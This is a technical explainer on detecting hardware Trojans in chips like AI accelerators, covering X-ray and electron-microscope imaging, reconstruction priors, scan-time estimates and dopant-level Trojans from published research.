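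Seven tilts are enough because the camera is wide enough to view each point from a range of angles at once. Together, the tilts cover an arc of 78.5°. For an arc of θ, the vertical resolution is worse than the horizontal by a factor of about 1/sin(θ/2), which is 1.6 here. The chip's holder and the platinum film prevent the instrument from covering all angles, so its data have the same kind of gap as data from other X-ray methods for flat chips.

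Finer wires will be much harder to image. The fourth-power rule applies here too, and Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) explain in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* that a smaller spot also emits fewer photons per second, typically in proportion to the square of its width or worse. Together, these effects mean that going from 80 to 40 nm resolution takes at least 64 times as long unless the electron source or detector improves. Fonseca and colleagues expect a better electron column to provide this twofold improvement in resolution. The finest lines at N3E are about 11.5 nm wide, so imaging them would require much finer resolution than 40 nm.

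Diffraction sets another limit. The software treats each wire's image as a simple shadow, which is accurate only for features larger than √(λz), where λ is the wavelength and z the distance from the spot to the wire. At 10 keV and a distance of 10 µm, this is 35 nm. For finer features, the software would have to calculate how the waves spread.

To go below 100 nm, the NIST team has proposed replacing the continuous platinum film with tiny metal structures. X-rays of the right energy would then come only from these structures, even if the electron beam were wider. The superconducting sensors would become useful again because they could distinguish these X-rays from the others.

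The preparation makes the chip unusable. The team milled away the coarse upper wiring, leaving three wiring layers and three via layers, glued the chip to a carbon support and thinned the silicon to 8.5 µm. They still call the method non-destructive because anyone can repeat the measurement on the same sample. Removing the upper wiring was not strictly necessary, but it made the scan faster. An inspector looking for rerouted wires would have to leave those layers in place or photograph each one before removing it.

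Levine and colleagues point out, however, that a laboratory instrument suits the security requirements of governments and companies better than a synchrotron does. The owner of a confidential design may not want to take the chip and its layout to a shared facility.

### Three wiring layers against their layout

Levine and colleagues compared the first NIST reconstruction with the chip's GDSII file, structure by structure, over an area of about 100 µm². They used the file only after the reconstruction was complete. All three wiring layers matched the file, including the smallest features in the lowest layer. The team knew of no similar comparison, although *Chip Scan* had already compared one layer at a much finer node.

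The image also showed the foundry's filler metal, which was not in the file. The filler, copper or tungsten squares about 0.7 µm wide, covered the empty areas in a regular grid and dominated the image. A program that flagged all metal missing from the file would have flagged every square.

The squares were regularly spaced, 1.3 µm apart, and none were within 0.9 µm of any wiring. If the foundry confirms that it follows such a rule, an inspector could set aside the squares that obey it and examine only metal that is off the grid or too close to a wire. This would not catch an attacker who replaced a legitimate square with something of the same size and shape.

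The vias that touch the transistors were harder to image than the wires. With X-rays between 9.1 and 10.1 keV, the wiring above them showed through and the vias barely stood out. When the team added X-rays between 5.4 and 6.4 keV, the vias became prominent but the copper wires looked no clearer, which suggests that the vias are made of another metal, probably tungsten or tantalum. The vias were where the layout placed them, but some merged with their neighbours in the image.

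The vias were separate in the chip and merged only in the reconstruction. The reconstruction software favours volumes in which the density does not keep switching between high and low, because noise often causes such switching, but so does a row of closely spaced vias. Levine and colleagues call the error "an easy mistake for the code to make". In a netlist, merged vias would appear as a short circuit between two wires.

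### Reconstructing a chip from fewer measurements

A preference of this kind is called a prior, because it is an assumption about the chip made before using the data. Levine and colleagues needed one because they had to calculate 7.5 million voxels from about 2.6 million measurements. Many different volumes fit such data equally well, and the prior determines which one the software produces.

*Physics-assisted Generative Adversarial Network for X-Ray Tomography*, by Guo, Song and colleagues (2022), gives a common way of including a prior. In simplified notation, the software looks for the volume f that makes this sum as small as possible:

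‖Af − m‖² + β · Ψ(f)

Here m is the measured weakening of the X-rays along each path, and Af is the weakening that the volume f would cause, so the first term measures how badly f fits the data. Ψ(f) is large for volumes that are unlikely under the prior, and β sets the weight of the prior. A good prior lets the scan use fewer angles or photons, because it rules out volumes that the data alone would allow.

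The simplest priors are general assumptions, such as that neighbouring voxels usually contain the same material. A neural network can learn more detailed priors from examples. Chips suit this approach because design rules make their patterns very regular.

*Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* tests such a network on a real 16 nm chip. A dense scan at the Advanced Photon Source recorded the chip from 349 angles. The team computed a crude volume from 29 of these angles and trained the network to turn it into the volume computed from all 349. They trained the network on one part of the chip and tested it on another, which measured 4.48 by 93.2 by 3.92 µm. Scanning and reconstructing this second part took 38 minutes instead of 68 hours, with no loss of quality by the team's measures.

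The 38 minutes do not include the dense scan of the training region. That scan would add less time per unit area on a larger chip, but an inspector would have to retrain the network for a chip with significantly different patterns, such as lines at 45°.

The team also did not have the layout, so it used the volume reconstructed from 349 angles as the reference. That volume came partly from a network trained to sharpen similar chip images. The scans stopped at 70°, so some layers were ambiguous even in the reference. The team left those layers out of the scores, although those are where a prior has to supply the most information.

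*Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (Kang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses no training examples. A neural network turns random noise into a volume. The software calculates the pictures this volume would produce at every measured angle, compares them with the real ones and adjusts the network, repeating the process 1,500 times. The prior combines the network's tendency to produce some patterns more easily than others with a preference for few abrupt changes.

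Kang and colleagues used 125 angles instead of 2,000 on images of a 16 nm chip from the Swiss Light Source, which cut the total time from 15.4 hours to 1.61. They consider the result better than the dense reconstruction in places, because it shows fine details with more contrast and fills in the missing cone more smoothly. But the scan did not measure what lies in the missing cone, so a smoother filling is not necessarily more accurate, and nobody can check it without the layout. They also left ambiguous layers out of their scores.

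Guo and colleagues tested learned priors in simulation, using artificial circuits from a program called CircuitFaker. Their network needed fewer photons than a reconstruction without a learned prior to reach the same error rate. The gain came from patterns in the circuits, since random objects have no patterns for the network to learn. The same group had already reported a gain on artificial circuits in *Advantage of Machine Learning over Maximum Likelihood in Limited-Angle Low-Photon X-Ray Tomography* (2021), and expected it to persist with experimental data.

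The most detailed prior would be the chip's own layout, which *Chip Scan* proposes but does not try. This would suit someone who wants to find manufacturing defects quickly, because the layout predicts nearly everything in the volume correctly. An inspector who suspects the foundry has more reason to be cautious about using it.

### Could a prior hide an alteration?

A prior built on the layout biases the reconstructed volume towards the layout. If a via is missing from the chip and the data are weak at that point, the software may draw it anyway. An inspector comparing the image with the layout would then find a match, because the image is partly derived from the layout.

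How often this happens depends on the strength of the data. If a missing via changed the measurements by 5.3 times the random noise, software that assigns equal odds to a present and a missing via would detect the gap in 99.6% of cases. Software that uses the layout to set the odds of a missing via at one in a million would detect it only about half the time, because the measurements would have to be more than a million times as likely with the via missing as with it present.

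The neutral software is more sensitive, but it would also report about 0.4% of the sound vias as missing, or some 4,000 in every million. The software that relies on the layout would report almost none. If vias were missing only by accident, one in a million might be a sensible estimate of how many are missing, and that software would make fewer mistakes overall. But an attacker does not remove vias at random, and can choose a change that produces a weak signal.

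The gap in the viewing angles makes this worse. Two different volumes can produce nearly identical images at every angle measured, and the choice between them then depends almost entirely on the prior, however many photons the detector counts. Guo and colleagues cite reports that networks that reconstruct a volume directly from the measurements can confuse such volumes.

The merged vias at NIST show that a prior can make an image misrepresent a real structure even when nobody is trying to hide anything. That prior did not use the layout, so its mistake appeared as a difference between the image and the design file, which an inspector would have noticed and perhaps wasted some time on. When a prior based on the layout makes a mistake, it makes the image match the file. The result is a false negative instead of a false positive, which is worse for an inspector looking for a Trojan.

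Networks trained on other circuits carry less of this risk. Their training shows them what wiring usually looks like but not which wire belongs in a particular place, so they are not especially likely to restore a wire that an attacker has removed. They could still repair a narrow cut, because wires in the training data seldom have one. They would be unlikely to erase a Trojan made of ordinary cells and wires, because it would resemble normal circuitry.

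The choice of training data matters, however. *High-Resolution Limited-Angle Phase Tomography of Dense Layered Objects Using Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tested an early learned prior on a layered object that imitated a chip. According to the later APT paper, this work used the design files as ground truth, which meant assuming that the object matched them. That assumption was fairly safe because the object's features were relatively large. If an inspector trained a network this way on a suspect chip, any alteration in the training region would train the network to reconstruct altered silicon as the intended design.

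Kang and colleagues' method checks its result against the measurements at every step, which limits how far the volume can depart from the data. The APT network makes its final volume in a single pass, and the method does not then test whether that volume would produce the measured patterns. Neither experiment included an altered chip, so neither shows how many alterations would still be visible in the reconstruction.

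An inspector can get some of the benefit of the layout without using it as a prior. The software could calculate the X-ray patterns that a chip built exactly to the layout would produce, and subtract them from the measured ones. Any remainder larger than the noise would suggest that the chip differs from the layout. The calculation would have to allow for rounded corners and the foundry's filler metal, which would otherwise cause most of the differences. The method would still miss any alteration that barely affects the patterns measured at the chosen angles.

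If a scan would take too long without a layout prior, the inspector can test how much the prior affects the image by running the reconstruction again with a false layout, in which some vias are missing and some wires have moved. Both runs should give the same image wherever the data are strong. If part of the image changes to match the false layout, the data there are too weak to show what is on the chip, and the inspector has to scan that spot again from more angles or for longer.

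## How long would it take to image a whole AI accelerator?

Scanning a doubtful spot for longer is practical when the sample is a few micrometres across. An AI accelerator, a processor built for machine learning, is tens of millimetres across, while the sharpest X-ray scan of a flat chip covered a circle 40 µm wide. Nobody has published a scan of a whole accelerator at the resolution needed for its wiring, so any estimate has to scale up from the speeds of smaller experiments. By this method, a scan would take months with a many-beam electron microscope and thousands of years with X-rays at the speeds reached so far.

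### The size of the chip

Rubin is the newest data-centre accelerator from the American chip designer NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA, it has 336 billion transistors on two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. That limit is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each die at around 800 mm².

Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports that TSMC makes Rubin's dies in N3P and that Rubin has about 62% more transistors than its predecessor, Blackwell, which therefore has about 207 billion. N3P is a 3 nm process that refines the N3E process described earlier. SemiAnalysis gives Blackwell's process as 4NP, which belongs to TSMC's 5 nm family.

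The estimates below are for a single die of 800 mm² with half of Rubin's transistors, or 168 billion. Depth also matters for X-rays, and the estimates use 5 µm, the chip depth Electronics360 gives in its account of the 4 nm X-ray image. An accelerator with thick power wiring may well be deeper, which would increase the 4 nm estimate in proportion.

### X-rays at the speeds reached so far

In its 4 nm scan, the group at the Paul Scherrer Institute recorded 14,000 resolution elements a second. A resolution element is the smallest volume that the method can tell apart from its neighbours, here a cube with sides of 4 nm. One square millimetre of chip, 5 µm deep, contains 78 trillion of them:

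(10⁶ nm × 10⁶ nm × 5,000 nm) / (4 nm)³ ≈ 7.8 × 10¹³

At 14,000 a second, this takes 5.6 billion seconds, or about 177 years. A die of 800 mm² would take some 141,000 years.

The published rate agrees with the rest of the experiment. In 40 hours it yields two billion cubes, enough to fill a cylinder 5 µm wide and 6.6 µm high, about the size of the pillar that the group scanned. But the estimate assumes that a scan of a flat chip could match the resolution and speed of the pillar scan, which nobody has shown.

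The estimate at 19 nm has a better basis because it starts from a flat chip. In the supplement to their 2019 paper, Holler and colleagues list 2,872 pictures at 67 seconds each, or 53 hours for a circle 40 µm wide. The circle has an area of 1,257 µm², so an 800 mm² die equals about 637,000 circles and would take 3,900 years to scan, or 4,400 years using the group's figure of 60 hours for the whole measurement. The circles would have to overlap to cover the die without gaps, which would take at least 21% more of them, although a continuous scan could avoid some of this overlap.

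Even a coarse overview of a die would take 30 years at the speed of the group's 500 nm scan, and it could not separate the wires in the top layers of TSMC's 7 nm process, which are about 360 nm wide.

The die would also be too large for the instrument, whose stage reaches an area of only 12 by 12 mm. Without a larger stage, a 26 by 31 mm die would have to be cut into a grid of nine pieces, and each saw cut would destroy a strip of circuitry.

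### What a brighter source would change

These scans were made before the Swiss Light Source was upgraded. Only a few per cent of the light at cSAXS, the beamline where the group works, was then coherent enough for ptychography, according to the magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis. The table applies the expected 40-fold gain in coherent flux from the new storage ring, and the hoped-for 10,000-fold gain with further changes to the beamline.

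| 800 mm² die | Speed reached before the upgrade | 40 times the coherent flux | 10,000 times the coherent flux |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays at 4 nm | 141,000 years | 3,500 years | 14 years |
| X-rays at 19 nm | 3,900 years | 97 years | 142 days |

In *cSAXS @ SLS-2*, a proposal for rebuilding the beamline, Menzel (2018) divides the hundredfold gain expected from the source into a factor of about 32 from the new ring and about 3 from a new undulator, the row of magnets in which the electrons emit X-rays. Menzel also notes that the full 10,000-fold gain can be applied in full to only one aspect of a scan. It could improve the resolution of the 2017 scan from 14 to 1.4 nm, enlarge its volume from 1,800 to 18 million µm³, or shorten it from 22 hours to 8 seconds.

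The volume figure gives a rough check on the table. An 800 mm² die with a depth of 5 µm has a volume of 4 billion µm³, or 222 scans of 18 million µm³ each. At 22 hours per scan, this would take 204 days, at a slightly better resolution than 19 nm.

So far, measurements have confirmed only the first step towards these gains. Braun, Willmott and colleagues (2025), in *SLS 2.0*, report that the ring reached its full current in April 2025 and that its horizontal emittance is 35 times smaller than before. Emittance combines the width of the electron beam with the spread in the electrons' directions, and lowering it makes more of the X-rays coherent. The improvement is close to the factor of 32 that Menzel expected from the ring, but it describes the electron beam, not the X-rays that reach a chip.

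The Paul Scherrer Institute's *Sharper, smaller, brighter* reports that at a different beamline, an X-ray beam that was more than 100 µm wide before the upgrade now has a focus of about 20 µm. That beamline studies protein crystals and takes its X-rays from a bending magnet, which does not make full use of the new ring. The measurement shows that the upgrade improves the beam, but it can't be converted into a scanning speed for chips.

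Nobody has yet published a measured gain at cSAXS itself. In July 2026 the Paul Scherrer Institute still listed the coherent flux there as "t.b.d." and said it could not yet establish the beamline's performance. It had also postponed installing the mirrors, and *Chip Scan* relied on mirrors for one of its factors of ten. *The concept for hard X-ray beamline optics at SLS 2.0* (2024), a design paper, forecasts a performance increase of up to four orders of magnitude. The 97 years in the table are therefore a forecast, and the 142 days depend on several further steps that nobody has demonstrated together on a chip.

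### When photons are no longer the limit

Dividing the scan time by 10,000 assumes that everything else speeds up as much as the supply of photons. At 19 nm, a die needs about 890 billion diffraction patterns. To record them in 142 days, the instrument would have to take 72,000 a second, compared with about seven in 2019.

The detector may be too slow for this. Of the three types that Menzel compared in 2018, the fastest could deliver about 10,000 pictures a second and the other two about 2,000. A detector also has to count photons that arrive almost together. *Scanning through space and time* (2026), a review of a related kind of X-ray microscopy, warns that a higher photon flux is "only half the equation" because detectors must cope with it. Menzel gives a limit of about one million photons per second in each pixel for the detector type used at cSAXS in 2018, but Dong and colleagues used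 a detector at the new Chinese synchrotron that can count up to ten million.

Moving the chip also takes time. Menzel's proposal assumes 6 milliseconds per pattern, half of it for the stage to settle, which is 13 times faster than was possible on the instrument in 2018. At that rate, the patterns for one die would take 169 years, no matter how bright the beam was. A wider X-ray spot would reduce the number of patterns, but each would need more detector pixels to record the same detail.

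Another way to save time is to rotate the sample continuously while the camera records, instead of stopping at every angle. Wirtensohn, Flenner and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography* and cut the time lost to motor movements by a factor of 11 with no increase in flux. They used biological samples and a different form of ptychography, at a resolution too coarse for a chip's fine wiring, so the method would need to be tested on chips.

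The patterns also have to be stored and processed. At 1.5 million pixels each and one byte per pixel, the patterns for one die would fill 1.3 million terabytes before compression. Menzel estimated that processing the data during the experiment would require about 72,000 processor cores instead of 184. The estimate accounts for faster scans, larger detector images and software that handles thick samples, but it assumes only about 160 patterns a second. The 142-day scan would produce patterns over 400 times as fast.

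In *Chip Scan*, Holler and colleagues make a more cautious forecast than the one in the table. They predict that, with the full factor of 10,000, imaging one square millimetre at 50 nm would take less than 30 hours. At that limit, 800 mm² would take 2.7 years, at a resolution too coarse for the lower wiring. The paper does not show how they arrived at the 30-hour limit, and the true time could be much shorter. But the forecast is a reason to treat 142 days as the best case for 19 nm.

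### Electron microscopes

For an SEM, the time depends on the number of pixels. A line in the finest layer at N3E is about 11.5 nm wide, so between five and six 2 nm pixels fit across it, which is at the lower end of James's rule of 5 to 10. At that pixel size, an 800 mm² layer has 2 × 10¹⁴ pixels, and imaging it at an assumed 10 million pixels a second would take 231 days.

A firmer speed comes from the German microscope maker ZEISS (2015), whose specification lists a maximum of 1.22 billion pixels a second for a microscope that scans 61 beams side by side. That is 20 million pixels a second per beam, so a single beam would take 116 days to image the layer.

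The top speed doesn't include the time between pictures. ZEISS's *Speed revolution* states that a later model with 91 beams takes about six hours to image one square centimetre with 3.5 nm pixels. That is about 380 million pixels a second, or about four million per beam. This rate is a better guide to how long a large area would take. The next table uses it and assumes it stays the same for smaller pixels.

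| One layer of 800 mm² | One beam at top speed | 91 beams at the rate for a large area | Data at one byte per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 nm pixels | 38 days | 2 days | 65 TB |
| 2 nm pixels | 116 days | 6 days | 200 TB |
| 1 nm pixels | 463 days | 24 days | 800 TB |

Only some of a die's layers need the finest pixels. Suppose a die has two transistor levels, 14 metal layers and 14 via layers, which makes 30 images. The transistor levels, the five lowest metal layers and the five lowest via layers need 2 nm pixels, and 6 nm is enough for the other 18. The 91-beam microscope would then take 86 days and produce 2.8 petabytes (2.8 million gigabytes). If the gaps between wires are as narrow as in the Samsung processor described earlier, the 12 fine images need 1 nm pixels, and the totals rise to about ten months and 10 petabytes.

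Imaging projects have produced similar amounts of data before. ZEISS reports that researchers at Harvard used one of its multi-beam microscopes to image a cubic millimetre of human brain, producing 225 million pictures and 1,400 terabytes of data. The die would need about twice as much storage.

The microscope's image quality is a more serious uncertainty. The 2015 specification gives a resolution of 4 nm, so smaller pixels would not reveal correspondingly finer detail. It also gives a current of 570 picoamperes per beam, which at top speed puts only about 180 electrons on each pixel. Random variation in so few electrons is enough alone to make the image visibly grainy, and scanning more slowly to reduce the grain would increase all the times in the table. The machine also detects secondary electrons, whereas laboratories prefer backscattered electrons for metal layers.

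Existing equipment could nevertheless reach this speed. *Speeding up Chip Layer Imaging with a Multi-Beam SEM* (2019) reports successful preliminary tests of data processing for reverse engineering, and DiBattista and colleagues have since used a multi-beam microscope on their 10 nm chips. The same design can be extended to 331 beams. A laboratory can also buy more microscopes and image several chips from the same masks at once, while only a few synchrotrons can do this kind of X-ray work.

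Imaging time may then matter less than preparation. The chip has to be delayered between images, which is harder with a large die. A die 31 mm wide can be tilted only a third as much as one 10 mm wide. Cutting the die into smaller pieces would allow more tilt but would again destroy circuitry along the cuts. An error in any of the 30 steps may mean that the laboratory needs another chip.

### How many flags would someone have to check?

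The 2023 blind test produced about one false positive per 3,000 cells. At that rate, a die with a billion standard cells would produce over 330,000 false positives. If an analyst spent one minute on each, the review would take about 5,600 hours, or three working years.

A billion cells is a round number, since NVIDIA does not publish a count. If half of the die's 168 billion transistors were in standard cells averaging 20 transistors each, there would be about four billion cells and 1.4 million flags. Much of the rest would be memory, which software can check by comparing its identical rows.

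The rate is even less certain than the number of cells. It is an average over four chips with very different results, and it depends on the software's thresholds. Dorschel and colleagues point out that the 2023 method used thresholds chosen for that set of images. Its template matching is also sensitive to uneven brightness and to the seams between images. Like the specks that caused errors in the newer method at 65 nm, these faults depend on the laboratory's preparation and microscope, so they could be rarer or more common on an accelerator than on the four test chips.

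At 3 nm the rate might well be higher, because the cells are smaller and the images noisier. But flags often come in groups, and an analyst who sees a hair across a row of cells can deal with the whole row at once.

Comparing a second chip would remove most of the accidental flags. If dirt falls at random on one cell in 3,000, it would hit the same cell on both chips only once in nine million cells, which leaves about 110 flags per billion. The laboratory would have to delayer the second chip but would need to photograph only the places flagged on the first. An alteration made through the masks would appear on both chips and remain flagged. False flags that the software raises because of a cell's design would also remain, so the real number would be higher than 110.

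At the error rate that Gehrmann and colleagues measured, wires would add about six million errors for every billion metal lines. Producing a complete netlist would require far better software, however fast the microscope was.

### Imaging one block

An inspector can shorten the work by imaging only part of the die, such as the block that handles encryption keys, because nearly all of these quantities are proportional to area.

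| | Whole die, 800 mm² | Block of 1 mm² | Block of 0.01 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEM with 91 beams, 30 images | 86 days | 2.6 hours | 1.5 minutes |
| SEM data | 2.8 PB | 3.5 TB | 35 GB |
| X-rays at 19 nm, before the upgrade | 3,900 years | 4.9 years | 18 days |
| X-rays at 19 nm, 40 times the flux | 97 years | 44 days | 11 hours |
| X-rays at 4 nm, before the upgrade | 141,000 years | 177 years | 1.8 years |
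| X-rays at 4 nm, 40 times the flux | 3,500 years | 4.4 years | 16 days |
| False positives, at a billion cells per die | 333,000 | 420 | 4 |

The smallest block, a square with sides of 0.1 mm, could hold some 300,000 NAND gates at the density calculated earlier for the 5 nm process, enough for a small security circuit. If the 40-fold gain is achieved, X-rays could cover at most one such block at 4 nm resolution in an ordinary experiment. An electron microscope could cover several square millimetres in a day, not counting preparation. Removing 30 layers takes about as many steps on a small area as on a large one, so imaging a smaller block saves much less SEM work than the table suggests.

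A block also has to be large enough to contain the circuit of interest. Rubin has 224 streaming multiprocessors, identical units that do most of its calculations, or 112 per die if the dies are alike. Each occupies at most 7 mm². An SEM could photograph one in about 18 hours, while X-ray imaging at 19 nm would take 35 years, or 10 months with 40 times the flux. The image would not reveal a change that an attacker had made in any of the other 111 units on the die.

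The Swiss instrument's main attraction is that it can zoom, but this helps only if the inspector knows where to look. At the speed reached in 2019, even an overview of 1 mm² at 500 nm would take two weeks. The overview would show none of the fine wiring, so the inspector could use it to find a known block but not a small Trojan.

### The rest of the package

Rubin's package has two compute dies, so a full inspection takes twice as long as the estimates for one die. According to PC Gamer, NVIDIA showed a plan in October 2025 for Rubin Ultra with four compute dies.

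The dies communicate through a high-speed link in the package. Notebookcheck identifies the packaging as TSMC's CoWoS-L, which embeds small pieces of silicon with fine wiring under the edges of neighbouring dies. An inspector who images only the compute dies would miss a change in this wiring. The inspector also has to separate the connecting pieces from the package and check them as additional chips, against their own layouts.

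The memory adds far more silicon than the compute dies contain. Rubin has up to 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM4), in stacks of 12 memory dies. If each die holds 3 GB, there are 96 memory dies in eight stacks. Each stack sits on a base die that connects it to the processor, which brings the total to 104 dies. Assuming each is 100 mm², their combined area is more than six times that of the two compute dies.

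A stack is also too thick for 6.2 keV X-rays, so the laboratory would have to separate the dies or grind the stack away from one side. Higher-energy X-rays could pass through the stack, but every picture would show a dozen dies on top of one another.

The accelerator's designer also usually buys the memory from a different company and does not have its layout. Without the layout, an inspector can compare one memory die with another but not with a design. The base dies deserve particular attention because they contain logic and because, according to Notebookcheck, those for Rubin are customised. A customer who ordered a custom base die should be able to get its layout and could treat it as a third compute die.

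Power wiring on the back of the chip, which Rubin does not have, would complicate inspection further because a laboratory would have to remove metal to reach the transistors from either side. The extra layers are fairly coarse and would take little time to photograph, but removing them could leave the surface uneven just before the laboratory reached the transistors.

X-rays could in principle image both sets of wiring at once, but the sample would be thicker. If the back added 3 µm of wiring to the 5 µm assumed here, the 4 nm scan would take 60% longer at the same rate, and the software would have to correct for an even greater depth. Such chips often have a supporting layer of silicon bonded to the front, because the original silicon is too thin to carry the circuit. The laboratory would have to thin the supporting layer before the scan.

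## Which alterations could a sharp image still miss?

Even perfect images of every layer of an accelerator would miss some alterations. The images would record shapes and, through their brightness, something about materials, but some alterations barely change either. Others leave the silicon matching the layout, because the problem lies in the layout itself or in data that someone writes into the chip after manufacture. Electrical tests can catch some of these alterations, though an attacker who knows the tests can sometimes work around them.

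### Transistors with the wrong dopants

Dopants make a region of silicon either n-type, in which negative charges carry the current, or p-type, in which positive charges do. The region's outline is the same either way. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) presents designs for Trojans that change only the type of dopant in parts of a few existing transistors, so the wires, the gates and the outlines of the silicon regions still match the layout. An altered logic gate can give the same output whatever its input, or drive its output more weakly than it should. The team worked with layouts and simulations. They consider the change practical because a commercial method for hiding circuits from reverse engineers uses almost the same trick.

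Their first target was a random number generator modelled on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Such numbers serve as encryption keys, and each should be one of 2¹²⁸ equally likely values. The Trojan freezes most of the generator's internal state at values the attacker knows. In the version the team tested, only 32 bits remained unpredictable, leaving about 4.3 billion possible numbers. A computer trying a million a second would get through them in 72 minutes. The output still looks random to anyone who does not know the frozen values, and it passed the standard statistical tests of the US standards institute NIST.

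The altered generator also passed its built-in self-test, a circuit that checks the generator each time the power comes on. The self-test feeds in a fixed series of inputs and condenses the responses into a 32-bit checksum. A faulty circuit has a one in 2³² chance of producing the right checksum by accident. Because the inputs are always the same, an attacker can simulate different alterations until one produces the right checksum, which takes about two billion attempts on average.

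The second target was an encryption circuit built to hide its key from anyone who measures its power consumption. Altering two gates made the consumption depend on the key but left every output unchanged, so no functional test can detect this Trojan. In simulated measurements, the attacker's prediction for the correct key had a correlation of 0.997 with the consumption. The usual power attacks worked no better on the altered circuit than on the original, so an evaluator using them would find no new leak.

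The first example depended on its target's lack of scan chains, the extra wiring through which a tester can load and read internal values. Most chips have them, but Intel left them out of the generator because they could also help an attacker. Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015) point out in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* that scan chains let a tester check the internals thoroughly. Factory tests look for faults such as a gate stuck at one value. Trippel and colleagues likewise consider dopant Trojans detectable by testing after manufacture, since they are simple and give the attacker little control. The blocks most at risk are therefore those that the designer has closed to testers for security.

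For those blocks, Dubrova and colleagues propose a self-test whose inputs depend on a key. The owner programs the key into the chip after manufacture, so the attacker must choose an alteration before knowing the inputs. The alteration then has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing a 32-bit check. Alternatively, a remote server can supply new inputs for every test. Both versions catch changes in logic but not the power leak in the second example, and a foundry could also tamper with the self-test circuit. Becker and colleagues note that a self-test that never reported a fault would arouse suspicion, but a subtler change might not.

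### Making doping visible

Becker and colleagues assumed that electron microscopes could not practically reveal these changes in a large design. A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that electron microscopes could reveal them on a small chip. The chip was made in a 180 nm process and contained 100 cells whose function depended only on their doping. The team polished it down to the contacts and compared several kinds of image.

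Voltage contrast revealed the doping. At suitable settings, the microscope's beam knocks more electrons out of the surface than it brings in, which leaves the surface positively charged. The charge pulls some of the escaping electrons back before they reach the detector, so the spot looks dark. If a contact connects to a large conducting region, electrons flow in from that region and cancel the charge, so the contact looks bright. The size of the region depends on whether the silicon under the contact is n-type or p-type and on the type of the well around it. The SEM could distinguish all four combinations, and an ion beam distinguished some of them.

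The same cells could hardly be told apart under an optical microscope. This contradicts a remark in *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) that optical microscopy detects dopant Trojans. An inspector needs an electron or ion beam to distinguish the cells.

The number of pictures needed depends on how much the inspector wants to know. At a magnification of 1,500, one picture covered about 5,000 µm², or 194 logic gates, but only one of the four combinations stood out. Telling all four apart required a magnification of 6,000 and up to 16 times as many pictures. Sugawara and colleagues expect the result to scale to newer processes. If the number of gates per picture stays the same, a die with 21 billion gates (half of the 168 billion transistors assumed above, at four per gate) would need 108 million pictures at the lower magnification and up to 1.7 billion at the higher one.

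If a doping-sensitive image of one layer takes 16 times as long as the six days estimated for a finely imaged layer, it would need about 97 days on the 91-beam microscope, more than the 86 days for the complete stack of 30 images. It may take even longer, because nearly all the settings that Sugawara and colleagues list used slow scans, and the charge needs time to build up. Dorschel and colleagues also expect doping-sensitive images of uniformly high quality to be costly and difficult to obtain across a whole die. But at the same rate, a 1 mm² block would take only about three hours, and a random number generator is usually much smaller.

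An inspector with the layout may also manage with the lower magnification. The layout gives the expected brightness of every contact, and a gate stuck in the way Becker and colleagues describe should turn at least one bright contact dark. A transistor that is only weaker than designed would be much harder to spot, because its contacts may look normal.

Preparing a chip can destroy evidence of its doping, because the gas used to open it from the back etches away the silicon along with the dopants. A laboratory therefore has to image the doping before that step. This can be done from the back. *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside* shows doping contrast across an area of about 800 by 800 µm on an Opteron processor. However, contrast between regions is not yet enough to judge each transistor. *He-ion Beam Imaging for Accurate Hardware Trojan Detection* includes both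 SEM and helium-ion images. In the SEM images, heavily doped silicon and filler cells were both visible but difficult to tell apart, which would let an attacker swap one for the other.

All this evidence comes from chips older than an accelerator. In processes with fins, foundries usually grow the ends of the transistor as separate crystals, often of silicon-germanium for the p-type and silicon for the n-type. Swapping the types there would change the material as well as the dopant, which might make the alteration easier to see. A blind test on such a chip would show whether it does.

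### Can X-rays detect dopants?

The X-ray images described earlier depend on how many electrons the material contains, and dopants barely change that number. Sugawara and colleagues give a ratio of one dopant atom to about 242 silicon atoms. At that ratio, phosphorus would add 0.03% more electrons to the silicon, and arsenic, which is much heavier, would add 0.6%. Four nanometres of chip material delays the X-rays by about 0.2% of a cycle, so the dopants would change the delay by roughly a hundred-thousandth of a cycle at most.

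X-ray fluorescence is a more promising idea because it identifies elements. An incoming X-ray knocks an inner electron out of an atom, which then emits an X-ray with an energy characteristic of its element. How well this could work depends on the dopant. Arsenic emits X-rays at 10.5 keV, which pass easily through a chip's wiring. Phosphorus emits at 2.0 keV, close to the 1.7 keV of the far more numerous silicon atoms around it. Boron, the usual p-type dopant, emits at only 0.18 keV, and a fraction of a micrometre of silicon absorbs those X-rays. The signal is also small, because a 20 nm cube of silicon holds some 400,000 atoms, of which about 1,700 would be dopants.

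Fluorescence could still work, particularly for arsenic or for the germanium in newer transistors. But the success of Sugawara and colleagues is not evidence that it does, because they compared optical, electron and ion-beam images. A laboratory that offers fluorescence should be able to show it working on single transistors with known changes in doping, made at the same process node as the chip being checked. Without that demonstration, a fluorescence scan that finds no changes is weak evidence that the doping is right.

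### The smallest added circuits

A2, the analogue Trojan mentioned at the beginning, does add structures, so a sharp image can show it, but it adds very few. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) argue in *A2* that testing after manufacture leaves chips open to such attacks, and according to Communications of the ACM, the team built a backdoor into a chip to show how it could be done. In the 45 nm test system that Trippel and colleagues later used for *T-TER*, A2 needed two extra cells (a capacitor and a logic gate) and took up 20 places on the grid, compared with 91 cells and 1,444 places for a purely digital version.

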